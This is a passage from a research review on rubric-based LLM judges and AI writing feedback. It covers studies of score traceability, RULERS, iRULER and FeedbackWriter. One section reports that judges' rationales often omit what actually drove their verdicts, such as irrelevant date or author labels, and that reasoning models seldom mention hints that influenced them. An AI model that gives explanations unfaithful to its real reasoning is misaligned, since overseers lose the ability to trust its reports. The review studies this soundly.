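The ratings are reasonably trustworthy. Three teachers compared 150 pairs of comments for each quality, and the trained models matched the teachers' choice in 82 to 86 percent of cases. But the experiment can't show whether a rubric shortens feedback, because every prompt limited the model to three sentences per trait and included the rubric, the scores, or both.

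A later step in the same study shows that GPT-5.1 could produce very good or nearly worthless feedback under the same rubric and three-sentence limit. Chu and colleagues had it write eight versions of its feedback on each trait, all with the prompt that contained scores and the rubric. They used their trained models to pick the best and worst versions, which education experts then rated from 1 to 5 without further help from the models. For usefulness in revision, the best versions averaged 4.67 and the worst 1.30. For faithfulness to the essay, the averages were 3.62 and 1.53.

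The rubric's wording also mattered. For organisation, the best and worst feedback differed little, and neither improved the essays much when small language models revised them. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the rubric's level descriptions for organisation, which were broader than those for other traits and made it harder to give precise feedback.

### Is longer feedback worse?

Unlike the evidence above, two studies from 2026 deal directly with the length of comments. Both found only correlations, and neither tested whether a rubric in the prompt makes feedback shorter.

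*It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) analysed AI feedback in an online web development course. When students submitted incorrect code, the system could add a message from a language model to the usual test results. Across 4,437 such messages, longer ones were associated with worse results. For every additional 205 characters (one standard deviation), the odds of a correct next submission roughly halved. Students who eventually solved the exercise needed about 21 percent more attempts, and the next submission took about a quarter longer to arrive.

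Long messages may not have caused any of this. A serious mistake probably needs a longer explanation and takes longer to fix, whatever the explanation says. The analysis allowed for differences between students and exercises, but it had no measure of how serious each mistake was. Mihaylova and colleagues say their results don't show what would happen if someone shortened an otherwise equivalent message.

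The same data give some reason to doubt that fewer points are always better. The course used one format that addressed a single issue and another that gave a broader diagnosis with less guidance towards the solution. At equal length and reading difficulty, the broader diagnosis was associated with fewer remaining attempts in all three periods of the study. A limit that works for essays could be a bad idea for code, because fixing one fault can improve an essay, but code with two bugs won't pass until both are fixed.

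People may favor longer feedback when they are rating it rather than using it. Chen, Haldar and colleagues compared comments by nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 on students' explanations of short programs. Three researchers scored every comment out of 10. Average quality correlated with average length at 0.50, but with only ten averages, this was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.143). The paper nevertheless treats length as a confirmed contributor to quality, which this result does not support. The assistant with the longest comments on average wrote 83 words and scored 7.80, while another averaged 22 words and scored 8.23. The best averaged 65 words and scored 9.63.

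The raters' rubric could explain part of any link between a comment's length and its rating. It gave separate points for acknowledging what the student got right, identifying a flaw and offering guidance. A comment that does all three needs more words than one that goes straight to the flaw. A developer who selects or trains a judge with a rubric like this may unintentionally reward longer feedback.

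### The criteria or the limit?

iRULER shows how a system can seem concise while producing a lot of text. With four criteria and five levels, it generates 20 explanations, but users see only the ones they click on. The interface controls how much they read at once, and the rubric gives them a way to find the part they want.

Bai and colleagues credit the rubric's constraints with keeping guidance concise and focused, but they did not count comments or words of feedback. They recorded only the quality of the revised work, the time and number of rounds it took, and users' ratings.

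Participants' views in the interviews were mixed. One iRULER user liked that it showed exactly what a higher level required. But a participant who had a rubric with scores and no explanations hardly used it, because it offered only "very general things" such as advice to improve sentence structure. Another didn't know where to start because there were so many criteria. Most complaints about length concerned the suggested revisions. Besides the user whose texts kept growing, a participant designing a rubric said the AI's corrections created more work, since the longer version had to be reread and then cut. The essays in the writing experiment started at about 200 words, and some in a later sample of revised versions had reached 310. That sample included work from all three versions of the tool, so it doesn't show that iRULER was responsible.

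The evidence so far suggests that the output limit causes most of the reduction in the number of comments, and that the criteria modestly help a strong model choose them. But the SEFORA prompt with the limit also told the model to look for the most important point and gave it a fixed format for the answer. The researchers didn't test a prompt that asked for any one comment, which might do much worse.

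A judge can score the work on every criterion in a rubric and still show the writer only the one or two comments that matter most. The rubric's weights offer one way to choose those comments. In iRULER's example, a draft gains 6 points out of 100 by moving up one level on the criterion with a weight of 30, but only 4 on the criterion with a weight of 20, so the software could show the comment on the first. Whether teachers set priorities this way is an open question that SEFORA's data could help answer. Instructors scored separate traits in 295 of its drafts, so researchers could check whether they commented most on the traits where an improvement would have earned the most marks.

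## Does a rubric reveal why the judge gave its score?

People who call a score justified can mean different things. A score is traceable if anyone can work back from it to the level assigned on each criterion. A rationale is grounded if the evidence it cites is in the work, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the score. An analytic rubric with a published aggregation rule makes a score traceable almost automatically, and software can check whether a quotation is genuine. Faithfulness is much harder to establish, because a model's explanation of its score is also generated text and may not reflect how the model produced the score.

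Suppose a judge gives the paragraph about opening the library on Sundays level 2 for evidence and level 2 for organisation, a total of 4 out of 6, and explains the organisation level by quoting the sentence about old maps. The total is traceable and the quotation is genuine. But the file also contains the note "Written by a pupil, aged 12". When someone changes the note to "Written by a newspaper columnist", the same paragraph gets level 3 for organisation, and the new rationale lists the maps sentence as a strength because it adds local colour. The note decided the level, but neither rationale mentions it. The first rationale could therefore lead the pupil to cut the maps sentence, even though that sentence hadn't lowered the level.

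### Reasons written to fit a score

When a judge gives its score first, it will most likely follow with a rationale that fits that score. Even when the rationale comes first, the model may already be likely to give a particular score, perhaps because the essay is eloquent, and include only observations that support it.

Asking a judge for its reasons first often seems to change its verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that gave an explanation before the verdict with judges that gave only the verdict. Without the explanation, judgements on easy comparisons generally became less consistent, even for many strong models. On hard comparisons, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the best stayed the same or improved slightly. Even an explanation that affects the verdict can omit whatever influenced it most.

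Researchers had found such omissions in language models before they looked for them in judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) traces this work to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models often relied on hidden cues to reach an answer without mentioning them in their step-by-step explanations. Lanham and colleagues then developed ways to measure whether a model's answer depends on its explanation, such as asking for the answer before the explanation is finished. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that newer reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them.

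### Verdicts that follow a false label

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on judges. They asked six models to choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. They added an irrelevant label after each text, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts.

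On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labeled 2025 than when it was labeled 1950. Claude 3 Haiku's choices on creative writing shifted by 71 points, so swapping the labels must have reversed at least 71 of its 100 verdicts. In both cases, the model's reasons never mentioned the dates. An earlier paper, *The Silent Judge* (2025), also found that verdicts changed with the labels but the justifications didn't mention them.

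Two models mentioned the dates more often on the factual questions: Gemma 3 27B in 46 percent of its rationales and Qwen3 235B in 57 percent. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, the same models mentioned the dates in 0 and 5 percent of rationales, and their verdicts shifted by 31 and 29 points. A developer who finds that a judge's rationales disclose what influenced its verdicts on one kind of work therefore can't assume they will on another.

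These six models are old by the standards of late 2026, and none of them had a rubric. Tapwal and colleagues tested whether criteria help. They gave five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs of summaries with the same content, written by the same language model. They added true, false or meaningless labels about who had written each summary. One prompt asked only for a verdict and an explanation. Another told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In a longer procedure, "Proof-Before-Preference", the judge wrote notes on each of these criteria with exact quotations, then scored the summaries from the locked notes alone.

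Naming the criteria hardly helped. When the researchers showed the judges false labels and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 percent of cases with the plain prompt, 76 to 82 percent with the criteria, and 5 to 22 percent with locked notes. In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The judges' explanations reflected the padding, for instance by treating length as a merit, in 30 to 55 percent of cases with the plain prompt, 48 to 70 percent with the criteria, and 15 to 26 percent with locked notes.

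A judge may use a criterion such as completeness to justify a preference it already had. But these criteria had no level descriptions, so a full rubric might do better. Part of the success of locked notes also comes from ties. When no labels were shown, judges using locked notes correctly called 82 to 94 percent of the equivalent pairs equal, while judges given the plain prompt almost never called a tie. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

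A rubric can also introduce irrelevant influences on the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that when one prompt covers several criteria, a criterion's score can depend on its place in the list. Balancing the order over repeated judgements, instead of using one fixed order, made a significant difference in 6 of 12 comparisons. A rationale that cites weak organisation would not reveal that the score might have been higher if organisation had come first in the prompt.

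### The same verdict for different reasons

Even a faithful rationale may give reasons that an expert would reject. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the explanations that model judges and clinicians gave when deciding whether a chatbot's answer to a patient's medical question left out information the patient needed. Three models judged the answers using a three-point scale, a five-point scale with level descriptions, or a question-specific checklist.

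The judge and the clinicians both found an answer incomplete in 8,725 cases. The judge identified the clinicians' main concern in only 24.6 percent of these cases. Their concerns partly overlapped in 45.2 percent and were entirely different in 30.2 percent. The measure was generous because a judge got full credit for finding the clinician's omission, no matter how many others it listed.

In one case, the clinician and the judge both gave a low score to an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's critique called for advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. A developer who revised the answer based on that critique would have left out the clinician's warning.

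This doesn't prove that the judges misreported their reasons, since a judge could apply a different standard from the experts and report its reasons accurately. If an answer has many gaps, two sound lists of reasons could also have nothing in common. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also decided whether the reasons matched. Still, the result is a warning against relying on agreement with human verdicts alone, because a judge can match the experts' verdict and recommend the wrong fix.

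### RULERS: fixed criteria and quoted evidence

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a method that builds checks on evidence into the scoring. It targets three problems: a judge may interpret the same rubric differently from one essay to the next, give reasons that nobody can check, and use the scale differently from human raters. RULERS leaves the model unchanged and works in three stages.

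The first stage fixes the interpretation of the rubric. A language model converts the rubric into a package that contains the traits to score, a checklist for each trait, descriptions of the boundaries between scores, and rules for what counts as evidence. The model might have written a different package on another attempt, but the software stores this one and uses it for every essay. It also stores a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the package.

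In the second stage, the software divides the work into units such as sentences. The judge marks each checklist item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), and cites evidence from the text. The software then checks the citation against the text, using the rule for that type of item. To score a trait, it adds up the marks and divides by the highest possible total. If four items on organisation get 2, 1, 1 and 0, the result is 4/8, or 0.5, which becomes 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

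The third stage calibrates the result to the human scale. The software fits a regression on 200 pieces of work that people have already scored, to predict the human score from the trait scores, their squares and products, and a few other signals. It then matches the distribution of predicted scores to the distribution of human scores. If a new essay's predicted score is higher than 70 percent of the predictions in the calibration set, the essay gets the human score at the same percentile. If the judge is too generous, this lowers its scores to the human level.

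Hong and colleagues tested the method on argumentative essays (ASAP 2.0), summaries (SummHF), essays by English learners (DREsS) and short texts generated from structured data (WebNLG). The table shows quadratic weighted kappa against human scores, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For the calibrated column, they applied the third stage to the scores from an ordinary rubric prompt.

| Benchmark | Ordinary rubric prompt | Ordinary prompt, calibrated | RULERS | RULERS without quoted evidence |
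|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 | 0.683 |
| SummHF | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 | 0.374 |
| DREsS | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 | 0.509 |
| WebNLG | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 | 0.561 |

The calibrated column is the fairer comparison, because without calibration the ordinary prompt had no access to human scores. RULERS keeps a large lead on both sets of essays, but its lead on summaries shrinks to about 0.03. With 100 calibration examples instead of 200, RULERS scored 0.339 on summaries, below the calibrated ordinary prompt's 0.374.

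RULERS had the highest agreement of five methods in 14 of the 16 combinations of four benchmarks and four judge models. In the other two, Llama models judged summaries, and CheckEval's checklists had higher agreement than RULERS, by 0.259 to 0.206 with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.461 to 0.445 with the 70-billion-parameter one. Hong and colleagues suggest that these models may not have followed the structured rubric reliably on this task. Some of RULERS's wins were also narrow, such as 0.627 to CheckEval's 0.619 with GPT-4o on WebNLG.

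The researchers removed each stage in turn to measure its contribution. Agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.07 without the locked package, by 0.02 to 0.05 without quoted evidence, and by 0.04 to 0.11 without the matching of distributions. Several of these drops are too small to be sure of. On ASAP 2.0, for example, removing quoted evidence lowered agreement by 0.024, but the standard error without it was 0.041. A better reason to include quoted evidence is that a teacher can examine it and object.

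RULERS makes rationales better grounded, but the software can only confirm that a cited sentence exists and fits the rule for its item, not that the sentence is why the judge marked the item 1 instead of 2. Calibration accounts for part of the method's gain in agreement with human raters, but it makes the final score harder to trace because it replaces the simple sum that made an analytic rubric easy to follow. A student can follow the arithmetic from the checklist to the trait scores, but after that the mark depends on fitted squares and products and on the scores of 200 other pieces of work.

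### Predicting the verdict without the answer

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked how well the text of a rubric alone predicts a judge's verdict. They used 5,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, for which clinicians wrote separate checks. Four small models answered, and Qwen2.5 7B judged whether each answer passed each check. This produced about 43,000 verdicts for each answering model. The researchers also made a second set of about 11,000 from a harder part of HealthBench, and collected another 2,500 or so from ResearchRubrics, which covers research questions outside medicine.

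The researchers trained a classifier on 80 percent of the checks and tested it on the rest. Its only input was the wording of each check, without the conversation or the answer. On the main set, its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on the answering model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's success rates on checks that the answers passed and checks that they failed, so always guessing the same verdict scores 0.5.

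Plain accuracy is less impressive. For Gemma's answers, the classifier was right 82.6 percent of the time, while always guessing the more common verdict would have been right 89.4 percent of the time. The exact figures may also be unreliable, because the paper reports 20 cross-validation averages that each match the corresponding held-out result to three decimal places, which separate tests would almost never produce. But three other classifiers also predicted the verdicts well above chance, so the basic finding probably doesn't depend on one classifier.

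The finding is troubling because the judge is supposed to compare the check with the answer. If the wording of a check could trigger a failure on its own, the judge could fail an answer almost regardless of its content and then find something in it to quote. The rationale would still be grounded and the total would still be traceable, even though the answer had little influence on either.

The result could also be explained by some checks being harder to pass than others. Most answers will pass "Recommends seeing a doctor if symptoms get worse", and most will fail "Names a second-line drug and gives the correct starting dose". A classifier that sees only the checks could therefore predict many verdicts even if the judge read every answer. Checks that the answers failed were longer on average, which fits this explanation, since a longer check often asks for more. One way to test it would be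 to train the same classifier on clinicians' verdicts. If it predicted those equally well, difficulty would account for most of the result.

Bagaria and colleagues tried to separate them by changing the answers instead. For each of 493 checks, another model wrote one answer meant to pass and one meant to fail. The judge gave the expected pair of verdicts in 37.7 percent of cases, gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4 percent, and reversed the expected verdicts in 17.8 percent. A judge that tossed a coin for each answer would get the expected pair 25 percent of the time. Difficulty can't explain this result, since the judge applied the same check to both answers, but a weak judge or badly written answers could.

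They also kept the answer and reversed the check. The judge reversed its verdict in 16.8 percent of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2 percent for Llama's. In most of the other cases, the answer failed both versions, which isn't always a mistake. If a check requires advice to see a doctor and its reversal requires advice not to see one, an answer that never mentions doctors should fail both. The researchers inspected the reversed checks by hand, but an answer can fail both versions even when the reversal is correct in meaning. The judge in all these experiments was a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, and a current one might do far better.

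### Changing what the rationale cites

The most direct test of a rationale is to change only the feature it cites and see whether the score changes. If a judge cites the old-maps sentence as the reason for a level 2 in organisation, a tester can delete that sentence and have the judge score the paragraph again. Because any edit might change the score, the tester also needs a control, such as rewording another sentence without changing its role. The judge should score each version several times, since some judges give different scores to identical text. The rationale passes the test if deleting the maps sentence raises the level and the control edit doesn't.

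The available experiments mostly change a quality that the rubric names, not the particular fault that a rationale cites. In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) altered essays by English learners and school students in eight ways, such as adding spelling mistakes, simplifying the language or shuffling the sentences. Older essay-scoring models, trained on human scores, reacted to errors and simpler language but had trouble detecting a loss of logical order. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 reacted to all three kinds of change, and their feedback also reflected the edits. Yet without examples or extra training, these newer models agreed less with human scores than the older ones did, so a scorer can reach the right marks while ignoring a criterion.

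In a newer experiment with much smaller edits, *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits made a claim stronger, for example by deleting "may" or extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Others changed only the format, tone or order of clauses. Three people checked the edits without knowing which version was the original. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have changed it. Extending a claim to a new domain changed 44.5 percent of verdicts, and removing a hedge changed only 21 percent. So if one of these judges writes that a claim is "appropriately hedged", there is a good chance it would have approved the claim without the hedge.

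Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, tested whether scoring models use their criteria separately by changing the models' internal activity. They took good answers from an English exam in Taiwan and had a model make one quality worse, such as grammar or vocabulary. The average difference between a scoring model's internal activity on the good and worsened versions gave a direction for that quality. They then pushed the model's activity along one of these directions while it scored an answer. On answers with bad grammar, the vocabulary direction worked almost as well as the grammar direction. Across 25 models, the matching direction had an advantage of only about 2 percent of the effect, and it should have had a larger one if the models used their criteria separately.

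In the longer exam tasks, the models represented the criteria partly separately, but the score seemed to depend on something the criteria share, perhaps a general impression of quality. Huang and colleagues point out that human ratings may have the same structure. Separate rationales for grammar and vocabulary could then be two explanations of one impression. All 25 models had at most about 10 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions, so the result may not hold for the models people normally use as judges.

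A rationale can be faithful even if the score doesn't move. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied how language models explain refusals by systems with exact rules, where the true reasons are known. In one case, a family applied for public housing with assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own, either of which disqualified it. The model mentioned only the assets. That reason was true, but the family would be refused again if it reduced its assets and reapplied. Of 17,859 explanations that covered at least one true reason completely, 37 percent would have led to another refusal if the applicant fixed only what the explanation mentioned.

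Rubrics can have the same structure. In the library example, a paragraph stays at level 2 for organisation as long as at least one sentence doesn't serve the main claim. If two sentences stray and the rationale cites one, deleting that sentence doesn't change the level, even though the rationale was true. A tester can instead start from a version that has earned level 3, put the sentence about old maps back in, and see whether the level drops.

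## Do people revise better with rubric-based AI feedback?

Even specific, well-grounded feedback may not improve the next draft if the writer doesn't understand it or lacks the skill to use it. To measure a rubric's effect, researchers have to compare revisions by writers who get feedback from the same model, with the model using a rubric for only some of them.

Most trials of AI feedback compare it with no feedback, which doesn't show what a rubric adds. Chen and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 459 tenth-grade learners of English revised argumentative essays. One group got feedback from GPT-3.5, while the other got only a general instruction to revise. The feedback improved revisions slightly, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.19 (the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of the scores). A newer model might do better.

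### The iRULER writing experiment

Bai and colleagues recruited 48 university students, all native or fully proficient speakers of English, and randomly assigned 16 to each of three versions of their tool. The text version showed an overall score out of 100 and a general comment. The read-only version replaced the comment with a rubric and the model's score on each of four criteria: content, organisation, vocabulary and language use, but didn't explain the scores. The full iRULER had the same rubric, but users could click on it for explanations and suggested revisions. Users of the other two versions could also get revisions from a model, but they had to ask for them in a chat box.

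In a one-hour session, each participant revised one essay without AI, then two with the assigned version, for as many rounds as they liked, and then one more without AI. English learners had written these argumentative essays about part-time jobs for students or a smoking ban in restaurants, and human raters had scored them at around 60 out of 100.

Two LLM judges scored the essays before and after revision. The text-based judge gave a single overall score, and the rubric-based judge used iRULER's rubric. The table shows the average gains with AI help, users' ratings of the feedback from −3 to +3, and how much more people improved the last essay than the first when revising without AI help.

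| Measure | Text feedback | Read-only rubric | iRULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, text-based score | 16.1 | 19.2 | 26.7 |
| Gain, rubric-based score | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Helpfulness | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Correctness | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Change in unaided revision, rubric-based score | 4.2 | 6.3 | 9.7 |

Bai and colleagues set a strict significance threshold of *p* = 0.002 because they made up to 25 comparisons. By that standard, iRULER led to larger gains than text feedback on both the text-based and rubric-based scores, but larger gains than the read-only rubric only on the text-based score. The paper reports no significant difference in gains between the read-only rubric and text feedback.

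iRULER users needed significantly fewer rounds of revision than text users, who went through the most. They also found the feedback significantly more helpful than either other group did. Their confidence in writing, reviewing, revising and using rubrics rose more than text users' did, but not significantly more than read-only users' did. Text users' confidence in some of these skills fell. The groups' sense of control didn't differ significantly, although the paper's discussion refers to "significant gains in user agency".

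Some of these ratings may reflect the scores that users saw on the screen. One text user wanted to give up because the score didn't change after revisions. iRULER users saw their scores rise further, which could make any feedback seem more helpful and any writer feel more capable.

The results for unaided revision are more interesting because participants had no suggested edits to accept. iRULER users improved more than twice as much as text users, whose improvement may have come from practice. iRULER's advantage over the read-only rubric was significant on the rubric-based score but not on the text-based one, whereas the pattern with AI help was the reverse. Such a reversal is unsurprising with 16 people per group. Participants also revised the last essay within the same hour as the first, and both were on the same topic, so it isn't clear whether the skill would last or carry over to other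 subjects.

### How much did the criteria do by themselves?

The best evidence on the effect of criteria alone comes from users who got a read-only rubric. On the text-based score, they gained 3.1 points more than users who got text feedback, which is about 30 percent of iRULER's total advantage over text feedback. On the rubric-based score, they gained 7.6 points more, about half of iRULER's advantage.

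The share is probably larger on the rubric-based score because read-only users could see the rubric the judge would apply, while text users couldn't. Working towards the rubric's criteria is sensible in a course where the teacher marks with the same rubric. But a reader who has never seen the rubric may notice less improvement, which is consistent with the smaller gain on the text-based score.

The non-significant results do not show that any two versions were equally good. With 16 people per group and a significance threshold of 0.002, an ordinary test would reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, although having two essays from each person helps a little. The 7-point gap in the rubric-based score between iRULER and the read-only rubric could well be real, as could the gap between the read-only rubric and text feedback.

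The interviews suggest that criteria without explanations can prompt writers to work on something but may not show them how to improve it. The participant who hardly used the read-only rubric said that it had at least prompted a deliberate effort to develop the essay's content. The low vocabulary score didn't help, because this participant couldn't think of better words. An iRULER user recalled being frustrated before trying the suggested revisions, since the rubric "did not exactly tell me what to improve on". In a companion experiment on creating rubrics, users tended to rate scores without explanations lower than even a general comment.

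So criteria alone seem to help people decide which parts to revise, but most people need something more to decide what to change. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer adds criteria to an ordinary critique, because users of the read-only version got scores instead of comments.

The full iRULER bundled rubric-based explanations with one-click revisions. A user might do better because the explanation of a missed level was clear, or because accepting the model's sentences took less effort than asking for them in a chat box. Someone who accepts every edit ends up with an essay that is largely the model's work. A fourth group with explanations but no suggested revisions would have helped separate these effects. It would also have been useful to know how the essays scored when GPT-4.1, the model behind iRULER, revised them alone.

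### Marking work that the judge helped to write

GPT-4.1 suggested edits to help an essay reach a given rubric level, and the rubric-based judge then assessed whether it had. A model may rate its own prose more highly, and writers who see a judge's score after every round can learn to tailor their essays to that judge's scoring. The text-based judge is only a partial check because it is also an LLM.

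Two English tutors scored 96 of the essays without knowing which version of the tool each writer had used, and their total scores agreed closely with the rubric-based judge's. But the paper doesn't report the average scores the tutors gave each group, which would show more directly whether human readers also found the iRULER essays better.

The choice of essays also limits the result. Fluent speakers were correcting short texts by English learners, and better words and grammar can quickly raise the scores of such texts. Revising one's own argument is harder, partly because the writer already believes it makes sense.

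### FeedbackWriter: suggestions for teaching assistants

In a much larger trial, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called FeedbackWriter with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. For each of two assignments, students submitted a draft, received comments from a teaching assistant and handed in a revision. The teaching assistants used the system on 1,366 essays in all.

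The rubrics listed the ideas that an essay should contain. In an assignment about the growing preference for oat milk, one item was identifying oat milk and almond milk as substitutes. For each item, GPT-4o found the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the item and drafted one comment. When a student had ignored the almond milk market, GPT-4o drafted a question about how the two products were related in consumers' choices, without giving the answer. The assistant could insert the comment, edit it or ignore it, and students never saw the model's suggestions directly.

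Lu and colleagues randomly assigned teaching assistants and their classes to have AI suggestions for either the first assignment or the second. Both groups had the same rubrics and the same collection of comments from earlier semesters, so the trial tested the effect of the AI suggestions, not of the rubrics.

| Average | With AI suggestions | Without AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 47% | 50% |
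| Final draft | 69% | 67% |
| Quiz after the revision | 59% | 56% |
| Length of feedback | 286 words | 157 words |

Students whose assistants had suggestions started with slightly lower scores than other students and finished with slightly higher ones. After adjusting for first drafts, assignments and differences between students and assistants, Lu and colleagues estimated the benefit at 5 percentage points, or about two more rubric items. This is 0.50 standard deviations, which they compare to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile.

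That comparison seems to overstate the gain. Final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so a gain of 5 points is about 0.3 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The 0.50 figure presumably uses the smaller spread left after the statistical model accounts for differences between students and assistants.

The scoring shares a weakness with iRULER's, because GPT-4o marked the drafts with the same procedure it used to generate the suggestions. Lu and colleagues argue that this caused little bias, because students wrote the essays themselves and the suggestions didn't contain the answers. GPT-4o was therefore unlikely to be rewarding its own prose, but it could still have interpreted an item in its own way. If it passed an item only when the essay used a certain term, its comments would steer students towards that term, while an assistant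 working alone might accept a paraphrase. A human expert who marked 60 of the essays agreed with GPT-4o on 84.6 percent of the judgements. With 35 items per essay, that is about five disagreements per essay, compared with a benefit of about two items.

The students in the AI group also got far more feedback. Since the score depends on how many items an essay meets, an assistant who points out more missing items should raise it almost automatically. Final drafts scored about half a point higher for each constructive AI comment the assistant inserted. But the assistants chose which comments to insert, so this is only a correlation.

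Even the effect of the suggestions isn't completely separate from the effect of how the rubric was displayed. FeedbackWriter showed every rubric item beside the essay, each with its own comment box, while assistants without it had to open a spreadsheet. One assistant said that seeing all the items made it harder to miss one. Any teacher might get some of the same benefit from a well-placed checklist, without AI.

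The wording of the rubric items may also have mattered, although the researchers didn't test this experimentally. They had rewritten some items because GPT-4o lacked the context that assistants had from the course. For example, they replaced "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" with a request to explain why a particular loss to society exists and to mention that it is large. On first drafts, assistants overturned 4.7 of the model's judgements per essay in the first assignment but only 0.7 in the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics, but the two assignments also covered different material.

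### Better revisions without more learning

The day after each revision was due, students could take an extra-credit quiz on the ideas in the assignment. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between the groups. The three-point gap in the table comes mostly from the mix of quizzes. Scores were about 35 points lower on the second quiz, which made up 59 percent of the quizzes in the group without suggestions but 49 percent in the group with them. That difference alone would produce a gap of about 3 points.

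The quiz is important because the people who marked it didn't know which students had received AI-assisted feedback. It is also the only outcome marked by people for which either experiment reports results by group. A student can add a missing point after a well-aimed question and still not understand it well enough to answer a new question about it.

Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gives students too little practice with each idea, and that a longer programme might produce learning. Students with better final drafts scored higher on the quiz, but able and hard-working students would probably do well on both anyway. The trial supports using such a system to improve an assignment, but gives little reason to expect students to remember more economics.

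The assistants also took about as long to mark an essay with the suggestions as without them, partly because they checked and edited what the model had written. They liked the system anyway, and one dreaded marking the next assignment without it.

### Feedback that people like

Many researchers measure what students think of feedback, which is easier than measuring how they revise. Liu, Simion and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality*, showed computer science students three anonymous pieces of feedback on their own assignments. One came from GPT-4, one from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and one from a teaching assistant or instructor. The prompt for both models included the course rubric and instructions to address every criterion, explain their reasoning and suggest improvements.

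Among 80 students in an operating systems course, 61 percent preferred Llama's feedback, 24 percent the human's and 15 percent GPT-4's. Among 176 students in an introductory course, 55 percent preferred Llama's, 15 percent the human's and 30 percent GPT-4's. But all seven respondents in a small writing course preferred the instructor's comments. The markers in the introductory course had tight deadlines and wrote short summaries, so students there were comparing AI feedback with human feedback written in a hurry. Both models had the rubric, so the results don't show whether the rubric was why students liked the AI feedback.

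Better-rated feedback doesn't necessarily lead to better revisions. In *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026), 70 graduate students revised an argumentative essay using feedback from a teacher or from an AI with one of two prompts. The prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced much better feedback than the teacher did, according to a rubric for arguments, yet students who had the teacher's feedback improved their essays about as much. With only about 23 students per group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference in improvement.

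Students' opinions can also change with repeated use. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) followed 283 students in Estonia who wrote up to 13 short reflective essays and asked a chatbot of their choice for feedback on each. Students found the feedback helpful in 57 percent of 2,988 cases, but the share who said it gave them usable suggestions fell from 67 percent on the first essay to 43 percent on the last.

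Essays written after a student called the feedback helpful were no more likely to show deeper reflection. This is weak evidence against the feedback, because the course didn't require revisions and graders didn't mark depth separately. About 94 percent of the essays were also at the same descriptive level, which left little variation to explain. An AI detector classified 28 percent of the essays as likely AI-generated, so some students may have been getting feedback on text a chatbot wrote. Still, a developer relying on helpfulness ratings would have seen that most users were satisfied, without any evidence that their writing had improved.

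### The missing trial

No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate a rubric's effect on how well people revise with AI feedback. The closest is iRULER's comparison of its read-only and text versions, where the rubric replaced the critique instead of guiding it.

A good trial would have one model comment on people's own drafts and randomly vary whether the model had a rubric. The limit on the number and length of comments would be the same either way. Human markers who didn't know which group each writer was in would score the revisions. The researchers should also vary whether writers see the rubric, since it might help them even if it makes no difference to the model's comments. They would need nearly 400 people on each side of a comparison to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the size of the effect GPT-3.5's feedback had on English learners.

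Research on rubrics without AI offers some indirect support. A meta-analysis of 21 studies with control groups found that rubrics improved students' academic performance by an average of 0.57 standard deviations. Studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.45, or to 0.33 assuming the bias is severe. The results varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere between −0.56 and 1.70. Many studies also combined the rubric with other help, such as model assignments or practice in self-assessment, so the rubrics may not account for all of the improvement.

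In the vast majority of these studies, students received the rubric before starting the task, so they could use it to plan and check their work. This differs from receiving comments that someone else has based on a rubric. If much of the benefit comes from using the rubric directly, a system that puts it in the model's prompt and shows the writer only the critique would lose that benefit. iRULER avoids this problem by keeping the rubric on screen, and its read-only version, which gave no critique, produced gains equal to or slightly greater than those from text feedback.

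## Do scores agree better with human judgement when the judge has a rubric?

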